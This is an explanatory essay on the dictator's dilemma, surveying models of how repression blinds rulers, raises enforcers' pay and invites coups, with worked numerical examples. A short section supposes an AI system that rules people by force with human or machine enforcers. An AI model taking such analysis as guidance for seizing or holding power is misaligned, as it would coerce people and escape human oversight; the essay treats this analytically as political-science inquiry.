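# The dictator's dilemma: what ruling by force costs, and whether an AI would pay it

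## Three costs of ruling by force

The dictator's dilemma is a problem that economists and political scientists have described in rule by fear: the more a ruler frightens his subjects, the less he can learn about what they think of him. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that Party officials had called together to support him, and the crowd jeered. Film of the speech records his shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead, as Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*

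An autocrat, or dictator, is a ruler whom no free election or independent court can remove. He stays in office partly through repression, the use or threat of arrest, violence or other punishment to stop people from opposing him. His enforcers are the soldiers, police and secret police who carry out repression, or machines that do the same work. Repression often succeeds. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century and then retired, and Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke. But repression has three drawbacks.

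Ruling by force keeps a dictator ignorant of what people think. People who could go to prison for complaining keep quiet, and many will cheer as well, so a frightened country looks to him much like a contented one. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social or political pressure leads people to express views in public that differ from their private ones. When Ceauşescu spoke in Bucharest in December 1989, the organizers had told people where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing, according to *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989*, a teaching note from CHNM, a history centre at George Mason University. He could learn very little from that applause. Praise from his ministers and generals was also doubtful, since they had at least as much reason to flatter him.

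Another cost is paying the people who carry out the repression. Unlike clerks or farm labourers, they have the means to harm their employer, so the ruler has to offer them more than they would earn in ordinary work. Economists call this an efficiency wage, meaning pay above what is needed to recruit someone, so that he has too much to lose by being disloyal. Ronald Wintrobe, the economist who named the dictator's dilemma, thought that efficiency wages bought more loyalty in a dictatorship than in a company. Caplan (1999), in a review of Wintrobe's book, says this is because someone who loses his place in a system the government controls usually has fewer alternatives than someone who loses a job in a market economy.

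The last cost is the danger from the enforcers, which good pay reduces but doesn't remove. They can stage a coup, an illegal attempt by members of the state, usually soldiers, to seize power. They can also defect, refusing to defend the ruler against a revolt but not seizing power themselves, which can be just as fatal. The political scientist Milan Svolik describes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) how the Romanian army refused to go on using force against the population when protests spread across the country after the speech.

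### The idea before 1998

The Greek writer Xenophon described these costs in the fourth century BC in *Hiero*, an imaginary conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse. Simonides supposes that a tyrant must live more pleasantly than other men, and Hiero argues at length that he is wrong. When Simonides points out that nobody insults a tyrant to his face, Hiero asks what pleasure there is in the silence of people he knows think ill of him, or in praise he suspects is flattery. When Simonides mentions his wealth, Hiero answers that a private man can cut his spending to suit his means, but a tyrant's largest expenses go on keeping himself alive, and cutting those would be close to suicide. He says tyrants therefore rob temples and people to feed an army, even in peacetime.

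Hiero's sharpest complaint is about his guards. Hired guards could get far more in a moment by killing a tyrant than they earn in years of service, yet he has to keep them close. Simonides objects that armies in the field post sentries too, and sleep well enough. Hiero replies that "your sentries have sentries in front of them—the laws". Xenophon has him add that a despot hires his guards the way a farmer hires harvesters. The argument holds even if the guards are not unusually wicked, because a tyrant's bodyguard, unlike a citizen army, answers to nothing besides the man it protects. Svolik makes the same absence one of the two basic features of authoritarian politics, in which no independent authority has the power to enforce agreements between the dictator, his allies and his repressive agents. The other feature is that violence is always available to settle a dispute.

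Hiero also admits to fearing his best subjects: the brave, because they might risk something for freedom; the clever, because they might plot; and the just, because the public might want them as leaders. Once he has done away with them, he has only the dishonest, the self-indulgent and the servile to work with. The *Hiero* is a literary dialogue, so it isn't evidence of how the real Hiero lived, but it shows that a careful observer could state all three costs, and some of the links between them, more than two thousand years before anyone modelled them.

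In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Machiavelli argued that a prince cannot trust a capable mercenary captain, who will pursue his own greatness, and that an incapable one will lose the war. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448 and then joined them against Milan. Venice's own captain, Carmagnola, won for the city but then lost his enthusiasm. The Venetians expected no more victories from him and did not dare let him go, so they killed him.

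Machiavelli expected the objection that anyone with weapons will behave this way, mercenary or not. He answered that a prince should command his troops in person, and that a republic should send its own citizens and hold the commander to the laws. The advice to republics repeats Hiero's point about sentries. The advice to princes helps only with the troops one man can command himself, and a large state has many more than that.

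The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume made the argument general in *Of the First Principles of Government*. Force is always on the side of the governed because there are so many more of them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. An Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", Hume wrote, but he must have led his mamalukes or praetorian bands, the soldiers he depended on, "like men, by their opinion". By opinion Hume meant partly a sense that the government serves one's interests and partly a belief that the ruler has a right to rule. He thought fear was secondary to these. A tyrant's own bodily strength reaches only a little way, and beyond that his power depends on what other people think, or on what they suppose others think. The argument rests partly on the physical limits of a single human body, which matters once machines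 can do a soldier's work.

Wintrobe (1998) introduced an economic analysis of the problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the second chapter of *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. He starts from the premise that a dictator cannot use threats or money to find out whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had and applauded him after dinner, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argues that because subjects hide more from a ruler who threatens them more, a dictator has more to fear as his power grows. Gehlbach and colleagues doubt that this is always true, because the police who frighten people into silence can also break up a revolt before it spreads.

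### Revolt from below, seizure from within

Every autocrat can be removed by the excluded majority or by the people who share power with him. Svolik calls the conflict with the majority the problem of authoritarian control, and the conflict with those who share power the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. The second conflict has brought down more dictators, though popular uprisings are better remembered. Svolik collected all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means, meaning something other than natural death, an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

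| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention removed him | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so the 205 coups include both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the military overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana two years later. A count of successful removals is also a poor measure of how dangerous a threat would be if the ruler ignored it. Uprisings may be rare because repression works, or because each person who joins one takes a large risk for a benefit that everyone will share, including those who stay at home. Caplan thought that Wintrobe had not fully absorbed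 this last point. The categories also overlap, since insiders sometimes move against a leader because crowds are already in the streets.

Even so, given these numbers, a dictator has reason to worry about the army as much as the public. Defending himself against a revolt often makes a coup easier. To put down a large, organized and possibly violent opposition he needs soldiers, and soldiers who can do that can also remove him. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, in which an agent hired to do a job can use the position for its own ends. Svolik argues that soldiers who become indispensable in a dictatorship use their leverage, commonly to demand privileges well beyond what repression requires. The Egyptian military came to run a complex of commercial enterprises. The Honduran military won complete autonomy over its budget and leadership posts when it let Ramón Villeda Morales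 take office as president in the late 1950s. The cost of paying enforcers is therefore hard to separate from the danger of their revolt, since much of what they receive is in return for not carrying out a threat.

Rulers respond with coup-proofing, meaning measures that make a coup harder or less attractive, such as creating rival armed forces, purging officers, appointing loyalists and paying soldiers well. Hiero did this by relying on foreign bodyguards and avoiding training his own citizens as soldiers. Iraq's Baath party got rid of its military accomplices as soon as it had taken power in 1968. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who became president of Tunisia by ousting his predecessor in 1987, kept his army small and short of equipment.

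Keeping the army weak carries its own risk, because an army too weak to overthrow a ruler may also be too weak, or too resentful, to defend him. Mass protests drove Ben Ali out in 2011. It is hard to know whether a bigger army would have saved him or replaced him sooner, and he had faced that same uncertainty throughout his twenty-three years in power.

The danger varies widely between regimes. The military was directly or indirectly involved in about 30 percent of authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008, and its interventions tended to recur in the same countries, according to a later chapter of Svolik's book, *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*. Soldiers helped install or remove roughly two of every three Latin American leaders, while the Communist parties of Eastern Europe kept firm control of their armies for most of their time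 in power. Some rulers also gather so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Svolik calls them established autocrats, and he thinks they are rare but emerge by a regular logic. Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign army and Muammar Qaddafi to an uprising, not to their inner circles. With luck and ruthlessness, a ruler can nearly eliminate the risk of overthrow from within and still face the other threat.

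### An AI that serves a ruler and an AI that rules

How AI could help a human autocrat is a separate question from whether an AI ruling by force would face the same problems. Software that reads messages, recognizes faces or guesses who will join a protest might reduce his ignorance, and armed machines might let him employ fewer soldiers. But he would still be one man, dependent on whoever builds, repairs and directs the machines. Keeping his enforcers loyal might become easier, or he might need to secure the loyalty of the people who run the machines instead.

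The other question concerns an AI system that itself rules people by force. Its subjects would still be human, with the same reasons to hide what they think. Whether it would have to pay and fear its enforcers would depend on whether they were human or machines. Human soldiers might be as dangerous to it as Hiero's guards were to him. Machine enforcers might not need wages, but they could be dangerous if they didn't share the ruling system's aims or if somebody else took control of them. Hume's premise that a tyrant has one body and a short reach may not hold for a system that can run many machines at once.

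Evidence that a camera network makes a president safer does not show whether an AI ruler would face the same dangers. A human ruler who hands enforcement over to an AI system is a case in between. He would face what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to remove him. No AI system governs a population by force today, so nobody can study an AI ruler directly. Instead, researchers can take each finding about human dictators, work out which facts about human beings it depends on, and ask whether those facts would still hold if the ruler were an AI.

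### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the three costs with several methods, each of which has limits. With a formal model, they can work out exactly what follows from stated assumptions about what rulers and subjects want and know, but not whether real people fit those assumptions. With statistics on hundreds of rulers, they can find which conditions tend to accompany coups, but cause and effect are hard to separate because rulers who expect a coup take more precautions. Survey experiments can estimate how many people hide their opposition, though only at one time and in one country. Historians can use archives and case histories to trace how rulers reached a decision, mostly in regimes that have fallen and whose files have opened. Observers of today's autocracies can record what officials do with AI, but this evidence is recent, partial and entirely about human rulers.

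## Models of what a feared ruler can know

In Wintrobe's formal model, a dictator produces power from two inputs, loyalty and repression. He gets loyalty by rewarding supporters and repression by paying police, and he has to split his budget between them.

How much power a dictator produces depends on what he wants. Wintrobe's *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) compares two extremes. A tinpot spends only what he needs to stay in office and keeps the rest for palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts. A totalitarian wants as much power over the population as possible. Most real dictators presumably want both power and consumption, and Wintrobe's 1998 book lets them weigh the two in any proportion.

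An example with invented numbers shows why hard times push the two in opposite directions. Suppose that power equals loyalty multiplied by repression, and that each unit of repression reduces loyalty by one unit. In good times, each ruler starts with 12 units of loyalty. The tinpot needs 20 units of power to stay in office, so he uses 2 units of repression and keeps 10 of loyalty. The totalitarian wants as much power as he can get, which is 36, from 6 units of each. Then the economy shrinks and the starting loyalty drops to 9. The tinpot now needs 4 units of repression (4 times 5 is 20), twice as much as before. The totalitarian does best with 4.5 units of each, so he cuts repression from 6 to 4.5 and accepts less power.

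Wintrobe's own model is more general, but the reasoning is similar. The tinpot has a fixed target and must make up for lost loyalty with force. The totalitarian already represses up to the point where any more would lose him more than he gained, and he reaches that point sooner when loyalty becomes scarcer. Growth has the opposite effects, so a totalitarian whose country gets richer becomes more repressive. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) therefore concluded that if democracies want aid or trade to reduce repression in every kind of dictatorship, they should attach a human rights condition and tighten it over time.

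The historical evidence for these predictions is weak. According to *Purge to succeed*, Times Higher Education's review of the 1998 book, Wintrobe argued that the Shah of Iran fell because he made a tinpot's classic mistake of relaxing repression when the economy worsened, instead of increasing it. But without separate evidence of what a dictator wants, nobody can tell whether one who eases off in a slump is a totalitarian behaving as the theory predicts or a tinpot getting it wrong. Wintrobe also offered the Soviet Union as a case of a totalitarian regime easing off in bad times, but Caplan thought he had confused how rich the country was with how fast it was growing. When Wintrobe wrote that almost two decades of growth in China had brought no relaxation at all, Caplan replied that Mao's successors had sharply curtailed the horrors of the Cultural Revolution. Islam and Winer (2004), in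 *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, pointed out that any test of the theory that uses data on growth and civil liberties must let the effect of growth differ between kinds of regime.

A ruler in this model chooses his mix of loyalty and repression, but he can't count loyalty as he can count policemen, because his opponents pose as supporters. Wintrobe thought dictators compensate by building loyalty to themselves and breaking up loyalty among their followers, who might use it to enrich themselves at the ruler's expense. In his reading, Stalin's terror did this by replacing Old Bolsheviks, who were loyal to the Party or to each other, with an elite that owed everything to Stalin. The terror may have made the new elite more dependent on him, but it gave them at least as much reason to hide their opinions.

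### Why revolts take everyone by surprise

Kuran's work on preference falsification includes a model of how a country that looks calm can rise against its ruler within days. Someone who privately hates the regime can protest and risk being punished by the police, or stay quiet and live with pretending. The risk to each protester shrinks as the crowd grows, so at some crowd size, called his threshold, the discomfort of pretending outweighs his fear and he joins in.

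If ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever anyone else does. Everybody else needs to see at least two protesters, so nobody joins. If one of the 2s were a 1, the lone protester would bring out the person with a threshold of 1, those two would bring out the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten were protesting. The only difference is that one person is slightly angrier or braver, which lowers the average threshold from 4.6 to 4.5.

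A ruler who watched these ten people could not have predicted the protest, because someone who needs one companion and someone who needs two behave identically until the first companion appears. The protesters could not have predicted it either. Gehlbach and colleagues mention an argument by Susanne Lohmann, who studied the 1989 protests in Leipzig, that the extent of discontent became common knowledge among East Germans only after people had turned out to protest. Kuran's model also shows how fear helps a ruler. If the police frighten the first protester enough that he too wants a companion before he starts, nobody protests in either version of the example, even though the other nine people feel exactly as they did before.

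The model is better at explaining why revolts surprise people than at predicting them, because nobody can measure thresholds in advance. After any uprising, successful or not, it is easy to write down thresholds that would have produced it. The ruler in the example only watches, but a real ruler can call out troops before the second person arrives. He then has to judge how much opposition, if any, the quiet hides.

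### A ruler who hears cheering

Gehlbach and colleagues built their model around that decision. It has two players, a ruler and an opposition, and holding power is worth 1 to either of them. The ruler is either popular or unpopular with the public. Neither player can see which, and they start with the same estimate, p, of the chance that he is popular. Then the game runs in three steps:

1. The public cheers or jeers, and both players see it. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which is higher in a more repressive regime because more people hide what they think.
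2. The ruler decides whether to mobilize his security forces. If he does, he is certain to survive, but he pays a cost, which leaves him with a payoff of π. A more repressive regime has a higher π, because the security forces are already on the payroll and he needn't organize them at short notice.
3. The opposition sees what he has done and decides whether to challenge him, which costs it k. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilized.

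If the public jeers, both players know that the ruler is unpopular. He mobilizes and the opposition stays at home, so he spends resources but faces no dilemma. The interesting case is when the public cheers.

Picture a hundred rulers, with p at 0.4 and q at 0.5. Forty are popular, and the public cheers them all. Sixty are unpopular, and the public cheers thirty of those. So seventy rulers hear cheers, and forty of the seventy deserve them. A ruler who hears cheers should therefore put the chance that he is popular at 40/70, or 0.571. For any values of p and q, the same reasoning gives a belief of

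p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If nobody faked support, q would be 0 and the belief would be 1. If everyone did, q would be 1 and the belief would be p, so he would have learned nothing from the cheers.

The opposition has heard the same cheers and holds the same belief. If a challenge costs it 0.3, it will challenge an unmobilized ruler when it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 0.3, so its belief that he is popular must be below 0.7. With p at 0.4, that belief falls to 0.7 when q reaches 0.286. When q is lower, the opposition trusts the cheers enough to stay at home, and the ruler is safe without mobilizing.

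When q is above 0.286, the opposition will challenge unless the ruler mobilizes. Mobilizing gives him π for certain. Not mobilizing saves the expense, but he then survives only if he really is popular, so its value equals his belief that he is popular. The simplest assumption is that π equals q, so that both rise as the regime becomes more repressive. At q = 0.5, mobilizing is worth 0.5 and not mobilizing is worth 0.571, so he doesn't mobilize. The two are equal at q = 0.549, and above that he always mobilizes.

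The ruler's chance of survival is 0.571 once he has heard cheers. Before the public reacts it is 0.70, because that figure also counts the thirty unpopular rulers who are clearly warned by jeers, mobilize, and survive. The thirty who fall are all unpopular rulers whom the public cheered.

### Two corrections to Wintrobe

Wintrobe wrote that the more power a dictator has, the more reason he has to be afraid. With these numbers, that is true only while q is between 0.286 and 0.549. Over that range, his overall chance of keeping office falls from 83 percent to 67 percent as repression grows. Then it jumps back to 100 percent, because a very repressive ruler knows less than ever about what people think but mobilizes whether they cheer or not. At q = 0.6 he gives up 0.4 to mobilize, two-fifths of the value of holding power. Of the seventy-six rulers in a hundred who hear cheers, forty are popular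 and didn't need to mobilize. A ruler who doesn't know what people think has to risk either this mistake, which Gehlbach and colleagues call an error of commission, or the gambler's, which they call an error of omission.

The paper's other correction is to treat the dilemma as largely a problem of what the opposition believes. At q = 0.2 the public cheers fifty-two rulers in a hundred, and twelve of those are unpopular. All twelve think they are popular, but none of them falls, because the opposition thinks so too. Faked enthusiasm protects a ruler as long as the opposition believes it. He is in danger when repression is heavy enough that the opposition discounts the cheers but not so heavy that he does best to ignore them. On this view, he can ease the dilemma if he finds something that will convince the opposition.

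### Managed elections

The ruler needs a way to persuade the opposition that he is popular when he is, without always exposing him when he isn't. A fair election would always expose an unpopular ruler, and an election he was certain to win would persuade nobody. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, his best option is an election that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins as often as he can while victory remains believable. He can arrange this by choosing which opposition candidates may run or which cities election observers may visit.

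At q = 0.5, seventy rulers in a hundred have heard cheers. The forty popular ones all win. For a victory to persuade the opposition, at least 70 percent of winners must be popular, so at most about 57 rulers can win, 17 of them unpopular. The chance of winning, and so of surviving, is about 57 in 70, or 0.816, compared with 0.571 without an election. The thirteen who lose also lose power. In the model, the ruler decides on the election and the mobilization at the same time, so he can't wait for the result and then call out the troops. The paper justifies this on the grounds that it is hard to hold on after losing a vote that people suspect was rigged in one's favour, and it cites Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, who both had to step down after losing.

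This table sets out the ruler's position at several levels of repression, with p = 0.4, k = 0.3 and π equal to q.

| q (chance that the public cheers an unpopular ruler) | Belief that he is popular, after cheers | What he does after cheers, without elections | Overall chance of keeping office, without elections | Overall chance, if he can manage an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | Nothing, and nobody challenges him | 100% | 100% |
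| 0.3 | 0.69 | Gambles | 82% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | Gambles | 70% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | Mobilizes | 100% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | Mobilizes | 100% | 100% |

In the row for 0.6, the ruler prefers an election even though it makes him more likely to lose office, because it spares him from mobilizing, which would greatly reduce his payoff. With elections available, he keeps gambling until q reaches 0.698.

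Gehlbach and colleagues also let the ruler choose how repressive to be (q) before he hears anything from the public. Without elections, a ruler with these numbers does well at q = 0.286, just short of the point where the opposition stops believing the cheers. Going slightly further leaves him much worse off, and he can only make up the loss by going beyond 0.694, where his forces are easy to mobilize. If he can't build a state that repressive, he stays at 0.286. With managed elections he moves up to 0.5, because victories at the polls now persuade the opposition. In the version published in 2025, Gehlbach and colleagues stress that managing information can lead to more repression. But it can also lead to less. A ruler who could push q to 0.70 would do so without elections but would stop at 0.5 with them.

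Autocrats have long used such elections. The paper compares the French parliamentary elections of 1863 under Napoleon III, which his supporters won by a wide margin but not unanimously, with Vladimir Putin's victories in Russia. Ceauşescu allowed only candidates of a "national front" on the ballot, so his elections could not have persuaded anyone.

In this model the opposition learns from the election, and the ruler learns the truth too late to act on it. Other theorists see elections as a way for the ruler to find out how popular he is. *Authoritarian Elections*, a theoretical paper, models a dictator whom everyone expects to be strong but unpopular. He uses an election to gather information, keeps the result to himself, and stays in office by fraud. Knowing his popularity, he can direct favours more precisely to the elites and citizens he needs. This works only if voters reveal more in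 a polling booth than they would in the street, and they have little reason to do so if they doubt that the ballot is secret.

### Advisers who cannot take back a lie

A ruler also gets information from his advisers, who may be no more reliable than crowds. Vakhtang Putkaradze (2024), a mathematician at the University of Alberta, modelled their behaviour in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, an article that shares its title with Wintrobe's chapter. In his model, advisers report directly to the ruler and hide part of the bad news.

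Suppose the plan calls for 100 tonnes of steel and the country makes 90, so the true gap, v, is −10. If the advisers report 97, they have hidden −7, which Putkaradze calls e. The ruler sees a gap of only −3 and puts in the effort that would correct a gap of that size. In any short period, the true gap changes by α(e − v), where α measures how quickly his orders take effect, plus a random shock such as a bad harvest. His orders therefore push the true gap towards e, where the reports match the plan, and e gets steadily worse because the advisers hide more the further the country is off course.

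Putkaradze assumes that the lies never shrink. An adviser who started telling the truth would appear to be reporting a sudden collapse. He would have to explain it without admitting his earlier lies, so the ruler would think him incompetent, or worse. Under this assumption, the gap in the simulated dictatorships shrinks to about a tenth of its original size in the first year or so, because new advisers have not yet begun to lie. It then grows to several times its original size after 150 months, while the gap that the ruler sees stays small. Listening to ten advisers instead of one doesn't help, since they all err in the same direction.

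These results depend heavily on the assumption. When Putkaradze let advisers quietly correct their figures while the gap was small, the simulated country usually stayed near its plan, although a run of shocks could still push it far away. He thought such skilful advisers were unlikely because dictators trade competence for loyalty when choosing them. The same trade-off is central to a model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* In that model, repression raises what the dictator stands to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty when choosing subordinates. This makes him likelier to adopt a disastrous policy, because nobody competent is in a position to stop him. Putkaradze also had no measurement of how fast lies grow. He assumed that they take about eight years to become serious, reasoning that most democracies encourage a change of leader after eight to ten years.

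He then compared the model with Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. He treated the official figures as the plan and subtracted Western estimates of the real harvest to get the true gap. With the speed of control and the growth rate of lies already fixed, he fitted the rest of the curve to these data. He also set the size of the random shocks to match the scatter of the data around the curve, which is why the simulated scatter matches. He did not test the fitted model on other years or another country.

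The comparison shows that official figures were well above Western estimates, and that a curve of this shape can fit the difference. It doesn't show that anyone deceived Stalin, because the Soviet government published its figures partly as propaganda, and a ruler can publish a false number while knowing the true one. Putkaradze cites historical work arguing, from Stalin's writings of 1932 and 1933, that he did not know the real harvest during the famine. That is better evidence than the curve, but it covers only two of the thirteen years, and Putkaradze assumes that the error lasted for the rest.

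### Assumptions that decide the answer

A small change in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusion. In the first version of Gehlbach and colleagues' model, which Gehlbach and Luo presented in Toronto in 2022, the ruler can adjust punishments to produce any level of self-censorship he likes, and the dilemma "disappears entirely". In the 2024 version, the level of repression is fixed by the time the public reacts, and the dilemma returns. Both results can be mathematically correct. Which version is closer to a given country depends on how finely its police can adjust what they punish, which is an empirical question.

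The 2024 version also uses one quantity, the regime's repressiveness, to set both how much people hide and how easily the ruler can mobilize. A real ruler might have excellent riot police but a public that speaks freely, or a silent public but a disorganized army. In the worked example at q = 0.5, he gambles because mobilizing is worth only 0.5 to him. If better-organized police made it worth 0.6 and people hid no more than before, he would mobilize. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma*, a re-derivation on a website that appears to publish work by AI agents, finds that the algebra holds up and makes the same objection. It also describes an appendix to the published article in which the ruler gets a signal of his popularity that the opposition can't see, as he might from secret police or AI surveillance.

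The values of p, k and q in the example are invented, so 0.286 and 0.549 are not estimates for any real regime. To place a real regime in the table, a researcher would need to know how often people there fake support, what the opposition loses by mounting a challenge, and what the ruler loses by mobilizing. Survey experiments can partly measure the first. Without those figures, a researcher could explain any autocrat's unexpected fall as a gamble that failed, and any autocrat's survival as a gamble that succeeded or was never needed.

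Most important, calling out the security forces always keeps the ruler safe in this model, no matter who is protesting. But Ceauşescu had sent forces against the protesters, and the army stopped obeying him. Gehlbach and colleagues instead describe him as a ruler who was misled by public displays and failed to mobilize in time.

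## Models of paying and trusting the enforcers

In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, the security forces always obey the ruler, who only has to consider the expense of using them. Other theorists assume that soldiers and police obey only when it serves their own interests.

An example with invented numbers shows why a ruler overpays his enforcers. Suppose he depends on one armed unit, and recruits would serve in it for a wage of 8. The unit has a 0.3 chance of seizing power if it tries, and power is worth 100 to it. If it tries and fails, it loses 10. On average an attempt is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10, or 23. The ruler therefore has to pay the unit at least 23, nearly three times the wage needed to recruit it. The extra 15 is an efficiency wage, which he pays only to keep the unit from trying to seize power.

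The premium depends on the prize and the risks. If the country strikes oil and power becomes worth 200, the wage rises to 53. If better defences cut the unit's chance of success to 0.2, the wage drops to 12. If the ruler can raise the unit's loss from a failed coup from 10 to 50, a coup isn't worth attempting, and he can go back to paying 8.

The last case raises a difficulty, because many dictators shoot failed plotters and still pay their soldiers well. One explanation is that a ruler who punishes plotters harshly also frightens people who haven't plotted. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) discusses Philip Roessler's research on coups in sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers' precautions against colleagues they distrust make those colleagues more anxious and more prone to violence. The threat of punishment no longer deters an officer who expects to be arrested whatever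 he does.

### Three choices for a ruling elite

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2007), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, built a model around this kind of wage. A rich minority governs a poor majority, which would vote to tax the rich if it could. The country needs no army for defence, so the only reason to have one is repression, and the soldiers come from the poor. The elite has three choices:

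- It can do without an army and let democracy come.
- It can raise an army and pay the soldiers enough that they have no reason to attempt a coup.
- It can raise an army, pay the soldiers no premium, and accept the risk of a coup.

The wage that prevents a coup is

β × [γM + (1 − γ)D].

Here γ is the chance that a coup would succeed, and M is what a soldier would get each year under a military government. D is what he would get each year as a civilian in a democracy, which in the model follows a failed coup. β is how much he values a payment next year relative to the same payment now. A soldier who joins a coup gives up this year's wage, and from next year he gets either M or D permanently. He stays loyal if receiving his wage every year is worth at least as much to him as that gamble.

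Suppose β is 0.9, γ is 0.3, M is 100 and D is 20 (again, invented numbers). The wage is 0.9 × (30 + 14), or 39.6, about twice what the soldier would have as a civilian. Failed plotters in the model go back to work unpunished, so loyalty costs more than it would if they risked prison.

In the basic version of the model, the elite never accepts the risk of a coup. A coup attempt disrupts the economy, and a successful one brings in a military government that taxes the rich as heavily as it can, more heavily than the poor majority would in a democracy. If the elite won't pay its soldiers enough to prevent a coup, it does better to have no soldiers and let democracy come. It chooses to pay that wage and repress when the army is good enough at holding down the population and when inequality is high, because a poorer majority would vote for higher taxes.

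Yet soldiers have overthrown elites that relied on them, as in Egypt under Nasser and in Panama in 1968. To explain these cases, Acemoglu and his co-authors add years to their model in which the elite is safe from both coups and democratization, and assume the elite sets soldiers' pay before it knows whether the coming year is safe. If dangerous years are rare enough, the elite may prefer to save money and risk a coup in a dangerous year. A ruler who hears cheers and decides not to mobilize takes a similar gamble.

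Oil and minerals make soldiers' loyalty more expensive, since a successful coup would give the soldiers the revenue. These resources also give the elite more to protect and more money for wages, so Acemoglu and colleagues find that they can make repression either more or less likely. They also find that resources make it harder for a new democracy to survive.

### Promises that soldiers don't believe

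A new democracy inherits an army it doesn't need. The soldiers know the government will disband the army as soon as it can, so they won't believe a promise of good pay in later years. To prevent a coup, the government has to use the short time before it can reform the army to give them enough to make up for what they would gain from ruling the country from then on.

With the same numbers as before, that single payment comes to 720 times γ. If a coup has a 0.1 chance of succeeding, the government has to pay each soldier 72, whereas the old elite would have had to pay only 25.2 a year. If the chance is 0.3, the payment rises to 216. But no government could raise more than 100 per soldier, which is what a military government would take. So once the chance of success is above about 0.14, the democracy cannot buy the soldiers off, and they attempt a coup. Both sides would be better off if the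 government could commit to paying the soldiers a decent wage for years, but nobody can enforce such a promise.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the promise is so hard to believe. They argue that an army takes time to disband, and that as long as it exists, the threat of a coup gives the government a reason to keep paying it. The problem is so severe in Acemoglu and colleagues' model because they assume the government faces only one dangerous period before it can reform the army. They also work out a version in which reform takes an uncertain length of time, and they note that an army that is hard to reform may help democracy last. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly a new government can get rid of the soldiers it inherited.

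In this model a dictator's promises are more credible than a democrat's, but only because he needs his soldiers again every year. If he stopped needing them, he would have the same credibility problem as the democrat. Iraq's Baath party got rid of its military accomplices once it had taken power, which gave other officers good reason to wonder how long a ruler would need them.

### When a general would rather not rule

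In the guardianship dilemma, a ruler facing a stronger enemy has to build a stronger army, which is then more dangerous to him. McMahon and Slantchev argue that this reasoning overlooks the fact that a general who takes over has to face the same enemy. For example, after soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, the country still faced a rebellion by Tuareg fighters.

Their model uses one formula for every fight. A general of competence θ with military resources m defeats an outside threat of size T with probability

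θm / (θm + T).

With θm equal to 2 and T equal to 1, he wins two times in three. The threat can be a foreign army or a revolt at home. The same formula gives his chance of overthrowing the ruler, whose own guards have a strength of 1, so that it becomes θm / (θm + 1). The game has three steps:

1. The ruler chooses a general and decides how much to give him, paying for each unit of m. The ruler can choose a general from a more or less privileged group, and b is how much the general gets out of life under the present regime, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (being the ruler).
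2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, which costs him c whether or not it works. If it fails, he ends up with 0.
3. Whoever is now in charge has to face the threat, and if the threat wins, he gets 0.

A loyal general gets b if he defeats the threat, so loyalty is worth b times his chance of defeating it. A general who rebels gets 1 only if he defeats the ruler and then the threat, so a coup is worth the product of his chances of winning those two fights, minus c.

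Take a general with θ = 1, m = 2, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. His coup would succeed with probability 2/3.

| Outside threat, T | Chance of defeating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | What the general does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 | Rebels |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.23 | Rebels |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.12 | Stays loyal |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Stays loyal |

McMahon and Slantchev prove that the general is loyal if T is at least

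(θm / c) × [θm / (θm + 1) − (b + c)],

which here is 20 × (0.667 − 0.5), or 3.33. A larger threat makes both choices worse, since the general may lose everything either way. But it reduces the gain from being the ruler, which he enjoys only if he survives, and it doesn't reduce the cost of the coup, which he pays regardless. When survival is unlikely enough, the gain no longer covers the cost. If c were zero, the size of the threat would make no difference to him.

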